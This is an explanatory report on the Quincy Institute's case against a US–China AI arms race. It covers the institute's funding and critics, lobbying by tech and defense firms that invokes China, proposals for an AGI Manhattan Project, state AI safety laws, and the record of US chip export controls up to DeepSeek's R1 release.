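# The Quincy Institute's case against a US–China AI arms race

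## The Quincy Institute, its argument about China and its critics

The Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft is a foreign policy think tank in Washington that opened in 2019. Its scholars want a less militarized American foreign policy, with fewer wars and more diplomacy between rivals, and in recent years they have applied that argument to artificial intelligence. Politicians in Washington commonly describe AI as a race that the United States must win against China. Writers at the institute and its magazine think this description makes both countries less safe, benefits companies that sell to the Pentagon and leaves little room for talks. Their objection rests on a broader claim about what China wants and why its relations with the United States went bad, which critics have attacked since the institute's early years.

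### Founders, money and publications

Five people started the institute: Andrew Bacevich, a historian and retired Army colonel; Trita Parsi, who had led the National Iranian American Council; Suzanne DiMaggio, a veteran of unofficial diplomacy with China, Iran and North Korea; the historian Stephen Wertheim; and the journalist Eli Clifton. They named it after John Quincy Adams, who said in 1821 that America "goes not abroad in search of monsters to destroy". In 2019 Bacevich told Boston University that the foreign policy establishment was "brain-dead", though he admitted he was overstating slightly.

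The institute's funding attracted more notice than its founders did. Kinzer reported in *In an astonishing turn* (2019) that the foundations of George Soros, a liberal financier, and Charles Koch, a libertarian industrialist, gave half a million dollars each. Individual donors added $800,000. Koch's support has continued, while Soros's has declined. The Quincy Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists Soros's Open Society Foundations in the $100,000 to $249,999 band for 2024, while Stand Together Trust, part of Koch's philanthropic network, gave at least $500,000. By May 2026, the donor list below Bacevich's *Letter from our Emeritus Chairman* no longer included Open Society. The donors in its top band were Stand Together Trust, the Lorien Fund, the Peaceshares Fund and Michael Zak, a former venture capitalist who sits on the board. The Ford Foundation approved a further $550,000 in May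 2025, to run until March 2027.

The institute took in $5.4 million in 2024 and spent $7.4 million. It says none of its money comes from weapons contractors or governments, though staff may accept in-kind help from foreign governments to attend conferences if management approves.

The Quincy Institute publishes briefs and longer papers by its staff and fellows under its own name. Its online magazine, *Responsible Statecraft*, has its own reporters but also publishes many outside contributors, so an article there may not reflect views held more widely at the institute. Authors commissioned by the institute or the magazine must disclose funding from any government that stands to benefit from their recommendations.

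Jake Werner, a historian of US–China economic relations, directs the Quincy Institute's East Asia program. Michael Swaine, a specialist in Chinese defense and foreign policy, joined the program after nearly twenty years at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Denis Simon, a senior research fellow who also holds a faculty appointment at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is mainly responsible for technology. The institute's staff page, *Board*, also lists James Park as a research associate in the program. Laura Mahrenbach, a non-resident fellow at the institute, works on AI and shifts in global power.

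### Restraint and the vocabulary of rivalry

Restraint is the school of American foreign policy that favors fewer military commitments, more diplomacy and war only as a last resort. Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2024) read the school's writings and interviewed sixteen of its members for *Competing Visions of Restraint*. They disclose that their own research centers take Koch money. They define a restrainer as anyone who wants substantially less US military engagement in at least one of East Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Restrainers have different reasons for this view. Realists think that American power abroad frightens other states into combining against it. Conservatives fear its effect on liberty and tradition at home, and progressives object that soldiers are sent to deal with problems they cannot solve, such as climate change.

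These groups disagree about China, and so do the realists among themselves. John Mearsheimer, a prominent realist restrainer, wants the United States to balance aggressively against China now. Priebe and colleagues cite him and Stephen Walt, who sits on Quincy's board, for the view that Washington should keep containing China and prepare to defend Taiwan. One can therefore accept restraint and still reject much of the East Asia program's argument.

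Zero-sum competition is rivalry in which each side treats the other's gain as its own loss. Race framing applies that idea to AI by assuming that either the United States or China will win. People who use this framing often see the finish line as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. They also pay close attention to compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, which is why Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China.

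In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to feel safer make another feel threatened and respond in kind. Missiles that a navy buys to defend its coast, for example, can also sink a neighbor's ships. The neighbor cannot be sure of the navy's intentions, so it arms too, and both states end up poorer and less safe even though neither wanted a fight. If one of them does want a fight, however, the other is right to feel threatened and to arm.

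### Werner's account of the conflict

Werner (2024) begins *A Program for Progressive China Policy* by arguing that leaders in Beijing and Washington both want economic growth and the political legitimacy that comes with it. In his account, both could have these before 2008 because open world markets promised growth to every major country. That promise kept the peace among them even as inequality grew.

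The financial crisis of 2008 broke the promise. America's recovery was slow and unequal, and its politicians began to fear that Chinese firms would take over the most valuable industries. China's exports to rich countries stalled, and its government inflated a huge property bubble to compensate. In 2015, China's financial system came close to a serious crisis. Leaders in each country came to suspect that their economy could grow only at the other's expense.

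Werner then describes a loop. Beijing makes moves in the South China Sea because it fears that the United States could cut off its trade. It finances construction across the developing world through its Belt and Road Initiative to find outlets for surplus production and secure raw materials. It subsidizes high-profit industries to avoid getting stuck at a middling level of income. Chinese leaders regard all of this as defensive, but American leaders feel threatened and respond with tariffs, limits on advanced semiconductors, and an attempt to destroy the telecoms company Huawei. These measures then confirm Beijing's original fears.

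Werner argues that exclusion also does political damage. The Chinese government tells its people that American criticism is a pretext for holding China down, and that anyone who repeats it serves a foreign enemy. People find this persuasive, he says, because US policy really does aim to keep China subordinate, and Chinese dissidents suffer as a result. In the United States, he argues, hostility toward China strengthens militarists and nativists and feeds anti-Asian racism. He also sees a military security dilemma around Taiwan and in the South China Sea.

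Because he traces the quarrel to a shortage of shared growth, his remedy is mostly economic. He proposes a worldwide system of labor rights as strong as the one that now protects investors, and far more development investment in poor countries. Every country would be free to pursue industrial policy, intellectual property rules would loosen, and health care, education and clean energy would become public goods everywhere. In the meantime, he would lower military tension and open arms control talks. He faults President Biden for not responding to China's February 2024 proposal for a treaty in which the nuclear powers would each promise not to use nuclear weapons first. He would also reduce US forces in Asia and help allies build up their own coastal and air defenses. He says these short-term steps only allow time for the economic reforms.

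The reforms require the US and China to cooperate on a scale they have never managed, and hostility between them stands in the way. Werner concedes that leaders on both sides doubt such reforms are possible.

His history also fits a simpler explanation, which is that China began to push harder because its economy and military budget had grown enough to let it. In that case, the 2008 crisis was incidental. Both explanations predict what happened in the South China Sea, but their predictions differ on what Beijing would do if Washington eased off. Since 2018, Washington has not eased off for long enough to test them.

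### The case for other audiences

Werner addressed the brief to progressives, and the institute published it jointly with two left-leaning groups. The institute said it was also trying to build a similar case for conservatives. Its *Responsible US–China Policy* (2026), a two-page guide for election candidates, contains much of what that case would need. The guide leaves out global labor rights and instead covers American jobs, critical industries, deterrence of Chinese aggression and a "credible U.S. military posture". On technology, the institute would keep controls on narrowly defined, high-risk fields and encourage collaboration in low-risk ones such as medicine. It advises candidates against the line "If China 'wins' in AI, chips, or biotech, America has lost" and suggests they argue instead that America cannot lead in innovation if it cuts itself off from a major source of new technology.

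In 2024 Werner wanted looser intellectual property rules so that wealth could spread, while in 2026 the institute wants enforcement against intellectual property theft. The two positions are technically compatible, but a voter drawn to one has some reason to be wary of the other.

Werner made conservatives a more concrete offer in May 2026, at a panel the institute held before President Trump's summit in Beijing. According to the transcript, the Quincy Institute's *Trump Returns to Beijing* (2026), he proposed letting Chinese makers of batteries, robots and electric cars invest in the United States if they localized their supply chains, met wage standards and transferred technology to American firms. China once demanded roughly the same of foreign investors. Kelley Vlahos, the magazine's editor in chief, cited a warning by Oren Cass, a conservative writer on economics, that Trump might be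 inviting in a predator. Werner agreed that Chinese companies cannot be trusted to treat workers well, but said the same of American companies and argued for relying on regulation. That addressed the concern about labor, but on national security he said only that the risks are real and that governments have managed them before.

### Critics and replies

The main academic attack came from Daniel Deudney and G. John Ikenberry, liberal internationalists who want the United States to lead through democratic alliances and international institutions. *Misplaced Restraint* (2021) describes a "Quincy coalition" that has common adversaries but no shared vision of political order. According to Democracy Digest, they charge that the coalition has a "woefully weak response" to Beijing's expansion and hegemonic aspirations. They argue that hindsight about Iraq offers little guidance for dealing with an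 illiberal great power.

Critics on the right were harsher. The Washington Free Beacon's *Quincy Institute Fellow Denies China's Genocide of Uighur Muslims* was about a 2021 tweet, later deleted, in which the non-resident fellow Joshua Landis attributed the genocide accusation to a "far-right ideologue" who had abused data. Landis then told the Free Beacon that China was cracking down on the Uyghurs but that he did not know whether the label was warranted. The Free Beacon also criticized Quincy scholars for appearing on Chinese state television and for talking about coexistence, as Chinese officials do. These criticisms are weak, because two people can use the same word for different reasons and one fellow's tweet is little evidence about a whole institute.

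The Free Beacon's other complaint, which deserves more attention, was that the institute's main report on East Asia denied that China was an existential threat and barely mentioned its human rights abuses. Swaine and two colleagues had published the report in January 2021. It warned against military dominance and zero-sum competition with Beijing, according to *Responsible Statecraft*'s summary, *Quincy Institute argues diplomacy & restraint over US military dominance in East Asia* (2021). A writer in The American Conservative, by contrast, singled out for praise its proposal to keep human rights advocacy separate from other issues. People inside Quincy have also suspected that it scrutinizes Washington too much and Washington's rivals too little. In 2022 the fellow Joseph Cirincione and the board member Paul Eaton resigned over the institute's line on Ukraine. Cirincione said that its experts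 ignored the horrors of Russia's invasion, an accusation Parsi called false.

The Quincy Institute and its allies replied quickly to Deudney and Ikenberry. In the institute's *Vindicating Realist Internationalism* (2021), a member writing for the others accused them of arguing by guilt by association. The member argued that opponents of the Vietnam War, from the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr to student radicals, disagreed about nearly everything else but were right about the war. *Responsible Statecraft*, in *Calling 'liberal internationalism' what it is* (2021), argued that liberal internationalism is armed American dominance under a kinder name and bears some of the blame for the present disorder. In *Answering a Misguided Polemic Against Restraint*, an outside ally observed that the critics had not cited anything the institute had published, which is a fair criticism. None of these replies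 settles whether China has hegemonic aspirations.

The charge of playing down Beijing's conduct does not apply to Werner's China brief, whether or not it applies to the 2021 report. In the brief, he calls the Chinese government "forthrightly autocratic" and says that its human rights violations rise to the level of crimes against humanity.

His argument is weaker on Beijing's ambitions. He holds that Chinese leaders do not want to overthrow the existing order, since it feeds their growth, and he cites their speeches as evidence of their attachment to open trade, including one that Premier Li Qiang gave to the World Economic Forum in 2023. But a premier courting foreign investors would say such things in any case. Werner gave better evidence at the Quincy Institute panel when he said that China has not intervened militarily abroad for almost fifty years, which is unusual for a rising power,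 though he allowed that it does push other countries around. That record carries some weight, but China was much weaker for most of those years than it is now.

Specialists outside the institute are divided. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Stopping the Spiral* summarizes an article in which Tom Fingar and David Lampton treat US policy as an important driver of Chinese behavior, a view close to Werner's. Brookings' *Does the United States need a China rethink* reports that much of the field has accepted an expansive interpretation of China's ambitions, but that there is no universal consensus.

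Critics also complain that Quincy blames Washington too much. Wertheim, who had by then left the institute, gave probably the best answer when he told The Nation that people who work on China policy argue over what the United States should do, not over whether China is a good or bad actor. An American think tank spends its time on the government it can hope to influence. But this answer works only to the extent that American policy changes what Beijing does.

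Mearsheimer's side of the restraint camp presses this point. Realists like him fear any state strong enough to dominate its own region, because it could then send its forces elsewhere without worrying about its neighbors. It makes little difference to them whether its leaders act from fear or ambition. Swaine and Bacevich at least offer a strategy for sustained rivalry, alongside one for the best case, in their 2023 Quincy Institute paper, *U.S. Relations with China*. They would move away from direct military intervention in a war over Taiwan while still arming the island and strengthening the alliance with Japan.

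### What the AI arguments need to be true of China

If the critics are right that Beijing wants to dominate Asia, how much of the case against an AI race fails along with Werner's account?

Denis Simon's part of the Quincy Institute's case survives the criticism because it does not depend on what Beijing intends. At the institute's panel, he contrasted AI with the Boston Marathon, which has a fixed finish line and a clear winner. AI has no agreed endpoint, its measures of progress keep changing, and other countries have joined the competition, including Middle Eastern states with plentiful electricity. He added that Americans focus on the frontier of the technology while the Chinese focus on putting it to use quickly, so the two efforts partly complement each other.

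Simon's point that AI has no finish line is a good objection to the race metaphor, but it doesn't settle whether a lead is worth having. Arms races have no finish line either, and a lead in one can still decide a war. Anyone who expects AGI soon will reply that AGI is the finish line, or close enough, because the first country to build it could use it to pull further ahead.

Other parts of the case are questions of fact that do not depend on whether China is hostile, such as who pays to promote the race and whether chip controls have slowed Chinese developers. The argument for preventing accidents also holds if China is an enemy, because a malfunctioning weapon or a misread signal can harm both sides. In its advice to candidates, the Quincy Institute is careful to base cooperation on this shared danger rather than on Chinese goodwill.

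The claim that America need not lose if China "wins" in AI is harder to defend, since it depends on what Beijing would do with the lead. The hope that looser technology restrictions would soften Chinese behavior also depends on Beijing's intentions. American restraint may calm Chinese generals if they want military AI because they fear American military AI, but it helps them if they want it in order to take Taiwan. An agreement to limit how far each country develops AI would face the same difficulty, because one side could cheat, whereas a crisis hotline requires much less trust.

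## Reporting on who promotes an AI race with China

Reporters can find out who gains from talk of an AI race without first working out what Beijing wants. The Quincy Institute's magazine has been investigating this since at least 2024, partly by sending writers to conferences where technology executives meet members of Congress. Its reporting focuses on defense tech, the newer and often venture-funded companies that sell software, drones and AI to the military. The magazine's writers document well what these companies ask for, but they have much less evidence that the companies get it by talking about China.

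### The 2024 Hill and Valley Forum

The Hill and Valley Forum brings Silicon Valley investors and executives to Capitol Hill. Its organizer, Jacob Helberg, was an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a data-mining company that sells battlefield analysis software. According to NYU's *A.I. Leaders Press Advantage With Congress as China Tensions Rise* (2024), Helberg wanted that year's event to build support for a harder line on Chinese AI, and more than 100 tech chiefs and investors were due to attend.

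A writer for Responsible Statecraft attended all four hours of the talks on May 1. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, spoke of defending Western values against China, Russia and the "pagan" forces behind pro-Palestinian protests. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI said that America had to "act really quickly". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told the audience that "if America and American companies lose, that means China wins". Senator Todd Young argued that Americans would have to accept drones that make "life and death decisions" because their enemies would build them. Other panelists wanted less regulation of the weapons industry. Cory Booker, a Democratic senator, told the AI executives on his panel that they left him "humbled and in awe".

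The writer concluded that part of Silicon Valley wants to free AI from nearly all oversight and that Congress is happy to help. The speeches support the first claim. The second needs evidence such as bills or votes, but the only success the writer mentions is the campaign to ban TikTok, which restricted a Chinese-owned app and did not deregulate American AI.

While advising Karp, Helberg also sat on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. The magazine quoted the charge that he "stands to benefit from ever-frostier relations between the two countries", which he strenuously denied. It also cited a Washington Post report that he had begun drafting an order for a future Trump administration to remove President Biden's AI rules.

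Helberg served on the commission from 2023 to 2024, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group. He had already written *The Wires of War*, a book that urged Washington and Silicon Valley to work closely together to win a technological war against China. He probably means what he says, but a sincere official can still have a conflict of interest, and his grew. He later got a State Department post in charge of economic diplomacy. Shaw (2025), in *Tech Insider Helberg Poised to Shape U.S. Foreign Policy*, reported on his Senate hearing for the job. Helberg and his husband, the venture capitalist Keith Rabois, planned to keep hundreds of investments, including stakes in SpaceX and OpenAI, although Helberg admitted that this raised the risk of conflicts.

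### The 2021 commission and Meta's advertisements

Responsible Statecraft made its broadest argument about lobbying in *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, published while Biden was still president. The article, which the magazine labels analysis and opinion, draws mostly on published reports and statements, plus one interview.

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, starts with the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which was chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In its 2021 final report, the commission warned that unless the United States acted, it would "likely lose its leadership position in AI to China" within a decade. According to the article, the commission also asked for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking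 equipment. Schmidt later founded White Stork, a startup that makes AI attack drones, and funded a think tank that promotes the same message. The article acknowledges that people like Schmidt may want both profit and American military superiority. White Stork fits the article's argument poorly, because it built its drones for Ukraine to use against Russia.

The author then explains that companies matter so much to the institute's argument about rivalry because most breakthroughs in AI come from industry, whereas governments controlled the nuclear arms race. A scholar quoted in the piece describes an AI security dilemma "driven by commercial and market forces not under the positive control of states". If that is right, Washington and Beijing could both want to slow down and still find it hard.

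The author reports that Meta spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, a "dark money" group (one that can hide its donors) that ran advertisements calling AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The author does not break the sum down by year or subject, so some of it may have paid for other campaigns. The advertising continued in 2025, when, according to Transformer, the group ran Facebook and television ads warning of an AI race with China. Meanwhile, Meta was publishing its most advanced systems as open-weight models, which anyone, including Chinese developers, could download and run. This is hard to reconcile with the alarm in the ads.

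The author's best example of a company putting speed ahead of caution is OpenAI. Jan Leike, who led a safety team there, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But OpenAI was under pressure from the market, and the author does not show that competition with China contributed to the problem. American companies would presumably still race each other if US policymakers never mentioned China.

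### The proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 Helberg's commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk reported that this was the first of 32 recommendations and that the commission wanted the Pentagon to help make the project a priority. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024) quotes Helberg telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and reports his view that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change often shift the balance of power. The commission stressed partnerships with private companies but, according to the article, gave no specific investment strategies.

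*Responsible Statecraft* had already objected to this way of thinking in *Forget regs*, complaining that advocates of speed recognize only the risk of failing to be first and leave no time to ask whether the race itself is dangerous. The most direct attack on the proposal came from outside the Quincy Institute. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely went through the commission's nearly 800-page report and found very little to support Helberg's statement about China.

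Most of the better evidence counts against Helberg. Transformer points out that AI+, China's main AI plan, concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths" toward general AI. Beijing also has not moved to centralize the country's compute, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers competing in other areas, including efficiency and adoption.

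Some evidence supports Helberg's view. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes a project that Huawei, a Wuhan development zone and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced in May 2021. They wanted a basis for "autonomously controllable AGI", although their immediate aim was to bring AI into the city's industry, science and commerce. Their goal is also harder to interpret because the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Some state-linked bodies in China do pursue AGI, but a project in Wuhan is far from a national race to build it.

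An American push to develop AI faster might provoke a Chinese one. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its 2025 AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told the group that this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. This is only one anecdote, but it illustrates the security dilemma.

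Some of the best-known advocates of competing with China rejected the commission's idea. Schmidt and Wang wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. According to Fortune (2025), they argued that a government crash program could lead to dangerous conflict between the superpowers, and they proposed deterrence, transparency and international cooperation instead. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) agreed with the commission that American leadership in AGI was vital but thought the Apollo program was a better model. Energy Secretary Chris Wright still called the AI race the "new Manhattan Project", according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025).

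The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission itself had moved on by 2025, when its top request was for a new federal body to handle economic statecraft, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The commission explained in its *2025 Comprehensive List of Recommendations* that export controls and sanctions were not being fully enforced as written.

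### Defense tech under Trump

Just before Trump returned to office, Responsible Statecraft's *New monopoly?* examined the companies' growing market power. It is another piece of analysis and opinion, based on press reports, company statements and television interviews. Palantir and Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons, were forming a consortium to bid for military contracts, and had reportedly approached SpaceX, OpenAI and Scale AI, among others. The investor Peter Thiel had funded most of them. His associates Helberg and Michael Kratsios were about to take government posts.

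The author calls the consortium an intention to collude. That goes too far, since military contractors often bid as partners and these had announced their partnership in a press release. The concern about concentration is better supported. *The Business of Military AI*, from the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, found that Palantir and Anduril had grown their share of defense revenue faster than most comparable contractors, and that industry leaders were taking a larger part in policy on buying, testing and overseeing the technologies they sell. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) adds that Anduril issued a 7,000-word manifesto asking for changes to Pentagon purchasing, while the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was demanding deregulation as it invested more than $1 billion in defense tech.

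The companies say they will save taxpayers money. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's co-founder, told CNBC that the country could spend less on defense "if you select the right companies". Lockheed Martin's finance chief predicted that greater efficiency could lead to a higher budget request.

Responsible Statecraft returned to the Hill and Valley Forum in March 2026, when the United States was at war with Iran. *Iran is real, but defense techies still prefer war gaming China*, which the magazine labels reporting, is based on the writer's attendance and on interviews in the lobby, mostly with unnamed people. None of the 25 sessions was about Iran, even though the military was using Palantir's Maven system to classify targets there. The writer inferred that the founders would rather talk tough about a hypothetical war with China than associate themselves with a real war with a rising death toll.

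Caution may explain that silence better than greed alone, because a company that cared only about sales would have advertised its record in Iran. An executive at a venture capital firm told the magazine that companies were keeping their criticism of the Pentagon quiet to stay on good terms with the administration. She was talking about the Pentagon's decision to cut off Anthropic for limiting military use of its AI, but the same worry would apply to the war. Another founder, who complained that sending munitions to the Middle East "undercuts deterrence in the Pacific", seems sincerely worried about China.

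Responsible Statecraft's other conference piece, *20 unhinged comments heard at an AI conference in DC*, is satire. It pairs unattributed remarks with the author's mocking "translations" and has little value as evidence.

### Profit and belief

Transformer supplies the strongest evidence that some executives use China opportunistically. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Two years earlier, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square to court the Chinese government. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that the claim "was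 just being used as a sales pitch". When OpenAI later advised the Trump administration on its AI plan, it mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked the country in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on AI training.

Others seem to believe it and also profit from it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and then started a hedge fund that invested in energy, chips and data centers. He probably believes his forecast, since he staked a fund on it. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026), an opinion essay that treats the China story as a way to avoid regulation, puts the fund at $45 billion before it collapsed that summer. The NonZero Newsletter's account of a daylong meeting of tech executives and politicians at the Capitol also allows that Silicon Valley's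 turn to hawkishness "may be rooted in sincere anxieties about the threat of China".

Palantir would profit from fear of China whether or not China was dangerous, so its profits are not evidence of whether that fear is justified. They are a reason to give Palantir's claims about China less weight and to look for other sources. The same applies to the Quincy Institute, which has donors with causes of their own.

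The race framing settles little by itself, because people who want the United States to win recommend opposite policies on export controls. Nvidia wants to sell more of its advanced chips abroad, so it profits from looser controls. It calls the controls "misguided" and says that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, similarly argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for tighter controls, arguing that China could overtake the United States if it built powerful AI first. If a commercial motive were enough to discredit a position, Nvidia's would also count against looser technology restrictions, which the Quincy Institute favors for its own reasons.

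Transformer's account supports the magazine's but is not wholly independent of it. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, was interviewed for *Forget regs* and co-wrote the forthcoming paper on which the Transformer article draws. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links to Anthropic and, under its former name of Open Philanthropy, funded two research organizations that influenced Biden's China policy. The article discloses this funding and still criticizes that policy, which makes it more credible. It also covers people whom the magazine mostly leaves out. Some of the officials behind Biden's chip controls came from research on catastrophic risk. They feared what AGI could do in the wrong hands and had no financial interest in selling weapons.

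### Whether the China argument stopped regulation

*Forget regs* makes the magazine's boldest claim, that race rhetoric had produced a "near total block for meaningful federal legislation". It offers three pieces of evidence. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republicans would not support meaningful AI regulation because they wanted to preserve American technological dominance. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, said policymakers who favor regulating AI change their tone when he brings up China. Hashim reasoned that experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works".

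Scalise's statement is the strongest of this evidence because he helps decide what reaches a vote, but it does not prove that China changed his mind. Republicans had many other reasons to oppose new rules on business. Andreessen's account is weaker because he is describing his own influence. Hashim's inference shows that lobbyists think the China argument works, though they also use other means. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a super PAC, a political fund with no cap on donations, that raised over $100 million to support friendly candidates.

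The justification given for Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI is easy to mistake for its cause. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks said R1 proved that Trump was right, but Trump had promised the repeal during the campaign, months before R1 came out. Biden's record also suggests that wanting to beat China doesn't necessarily lead to deregulation, since his senior officials were preoccupied with beating China at AI and still regulated it.

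Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had yet become law. One proposal, a discussion draft, had a single Republican backer.

Some states have nonetheless regulated AI developers. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California then enacted a milder law, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and allows only 72 hours for reporting incidents.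 Illinois will go furthest, requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

Lobbyists also used the China argument against state laws. The head of the American Edge Project warned that a "patchwork" of them would let China surge ahead, but three large states legislated anyway. *Forget regs* had suggested that national security arguments are especially potent in Washington, which could explain why these states acted and Congress did not. But Congress passes few technology laws of any kind, and stopping a bill there takes much less persuasion than passing one.

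## What chip controls and scientific separation have achieved

Washington's most forceful response to the idea that it is in a race with China has been to limit the chips that China can buy. Scientists in the two countries have also drawn apart, though no single rule required it. Writers at the Quincy Institute think that both changes hurt the United States and do little to hold China back. They are right that the chip controls have not stopped Chinese developers, but the controls seem to have slowed them.

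### How the chip controls work

Chip export controls cover both advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A company that wants to sell a listed product to China must ask the Commerce Department for a license, which the department may refuse. For years the United States aimed only to keep China a couple of generations behind. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The first of the new rules came out on October 7. According to the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024), they covered the whole supply chain for AI chips, including the work that Americans could do for Chinese chipmakers.

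The first rules restricted a chip only if it was both very fast at calculation and very fast at exchanging data with other chips. Data exchange matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that must keep passing results to one another. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, responded by making the H800 for China, which was in effect its top chip, the H100, with a slower connection. The Commerce Department stopped sales of the H800 in October 2023 by dropping the data-exchange test. It also extended the license requirement to more than 40 countries that might pass chips on to China. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for the Chinese market, the H20.

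President Trump's administration has both tightened and loosened chip controls. In April 2025 it banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. In July it reversed the decision and offered licenses. But the Chinese authorities, citing security concerns, told AI companies not to buy the chip, and Nvidia stopped making it, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*. The White House later allowed chip sales to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a share of the revenue, which The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* interprets as hedging.

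Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, which earlier rules allowed. The newest rule, in effect since November 19, 2026, requires a license for advanced chips in data centers outside China that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

### The Quincy Institute's objections

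In *Competition Versus Exclusion in U.S.–China Relations*, a Quincy Institute brief published in September 2023, Jake Werner wrote that every attempt to exclude China, however carefully drawn, "inevitably leaves gaps and loopholes". Washington closed the H800 loophole a month later, and the Stimson Center quotes Werner's line in its account of Nvidia's downgraded chips. Werner also argues that each loophole gives officials a reason to restrict something else. He compares a government that excludes a rival to an empire that conquers new land to protect its border and then has a new border to protect.

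He was right that the controls leak and largely right that they widen. Since he wrote, they have spread from chips shipped to China to chips in other countries' data centers. But the H20 licenses of 2025 show that they can also narrow. A rule that needs constant amendment may still be worth having. Tax codes, for example, still raise money even though governments have to keep amending them to close loopholes.

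Werner worries more about how Chinese leaders interpret the controls. They are counting on high-tech industry to replace the property bubble, and a ban on advanced chips threatens that plan. The ban is harsher than it first appears because the limit is fixed while the technology improves, so the best chip China may buy falls further behind every year. Werner expects this to strengthen Chinese officials who favor confrontation.

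He conceded that Beijing had so far retaliated mildly. It had limited exports of two niche metals, partly shut the American chipmaker Micron out of its market and held up some Western companies' business, including a merger Intel wanted. He predicted that Beijing would become more combative. Its refusal of the H20 fits that prediction, but it may equally have just wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

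Werner only touches on the claim that controls speed up Chinese self-reliance, when he notes that Beijing is reducing its dependence on America and its allies. The Stimson Center's essay, by an outside critic of the controls, makes the argument more fully. In 2014 China set up a national fund for its chip industry, which raised about $20 billion, and it added $32 billion in 2019. The results were poor, partly because of corruption and partly because Chinese technology companies preferred foreign chips, which were better and cheaper. The controls took that choice away, so struggling Chinese suppliers suddenly had customers who needed them to succeed, which subsidies alone had never achieved. Huawei replaced chips from the American firm Qualcomm in one of its phones and began sending engineers to help its Chinese suppliers improve. Castro made a similar argument two years later in *The China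 Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026).

This is a persuasive account of why Chinese chipmaking improved, though it doesn't show by how much. China was drafting plans to depend less on foreign chips in 2009, so some of the improvement would have come anyway. The essay also concedes that China will keep replacing Western technology even if Washington lifts the controls. Its account is therefore a better argument against having imposed the controls in 2022 than for lifting them now. Chinese companies might well go back to Nvidia if they could, but Beijing has shown with the H20 that it can tell them not to.

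### DeepSeek

Critics of the controls got their best-known example in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned nearly as well as OpenAI's o1. A month earlier, DeepSeek had reported training another model, about as good as OpenAI's GPT-4, for $5.6 million. Investors had assumed that such models required far more money and far better chips, and on January 27 the Nasdaq fell more than 3 percent.

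The $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not earlier research, salaries or chip purchases, so comparing it with an American company's whole AI budget makes no sense. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official who works on AI at the think tank CSIS, objected to the comparison in testimony to Congress that year.

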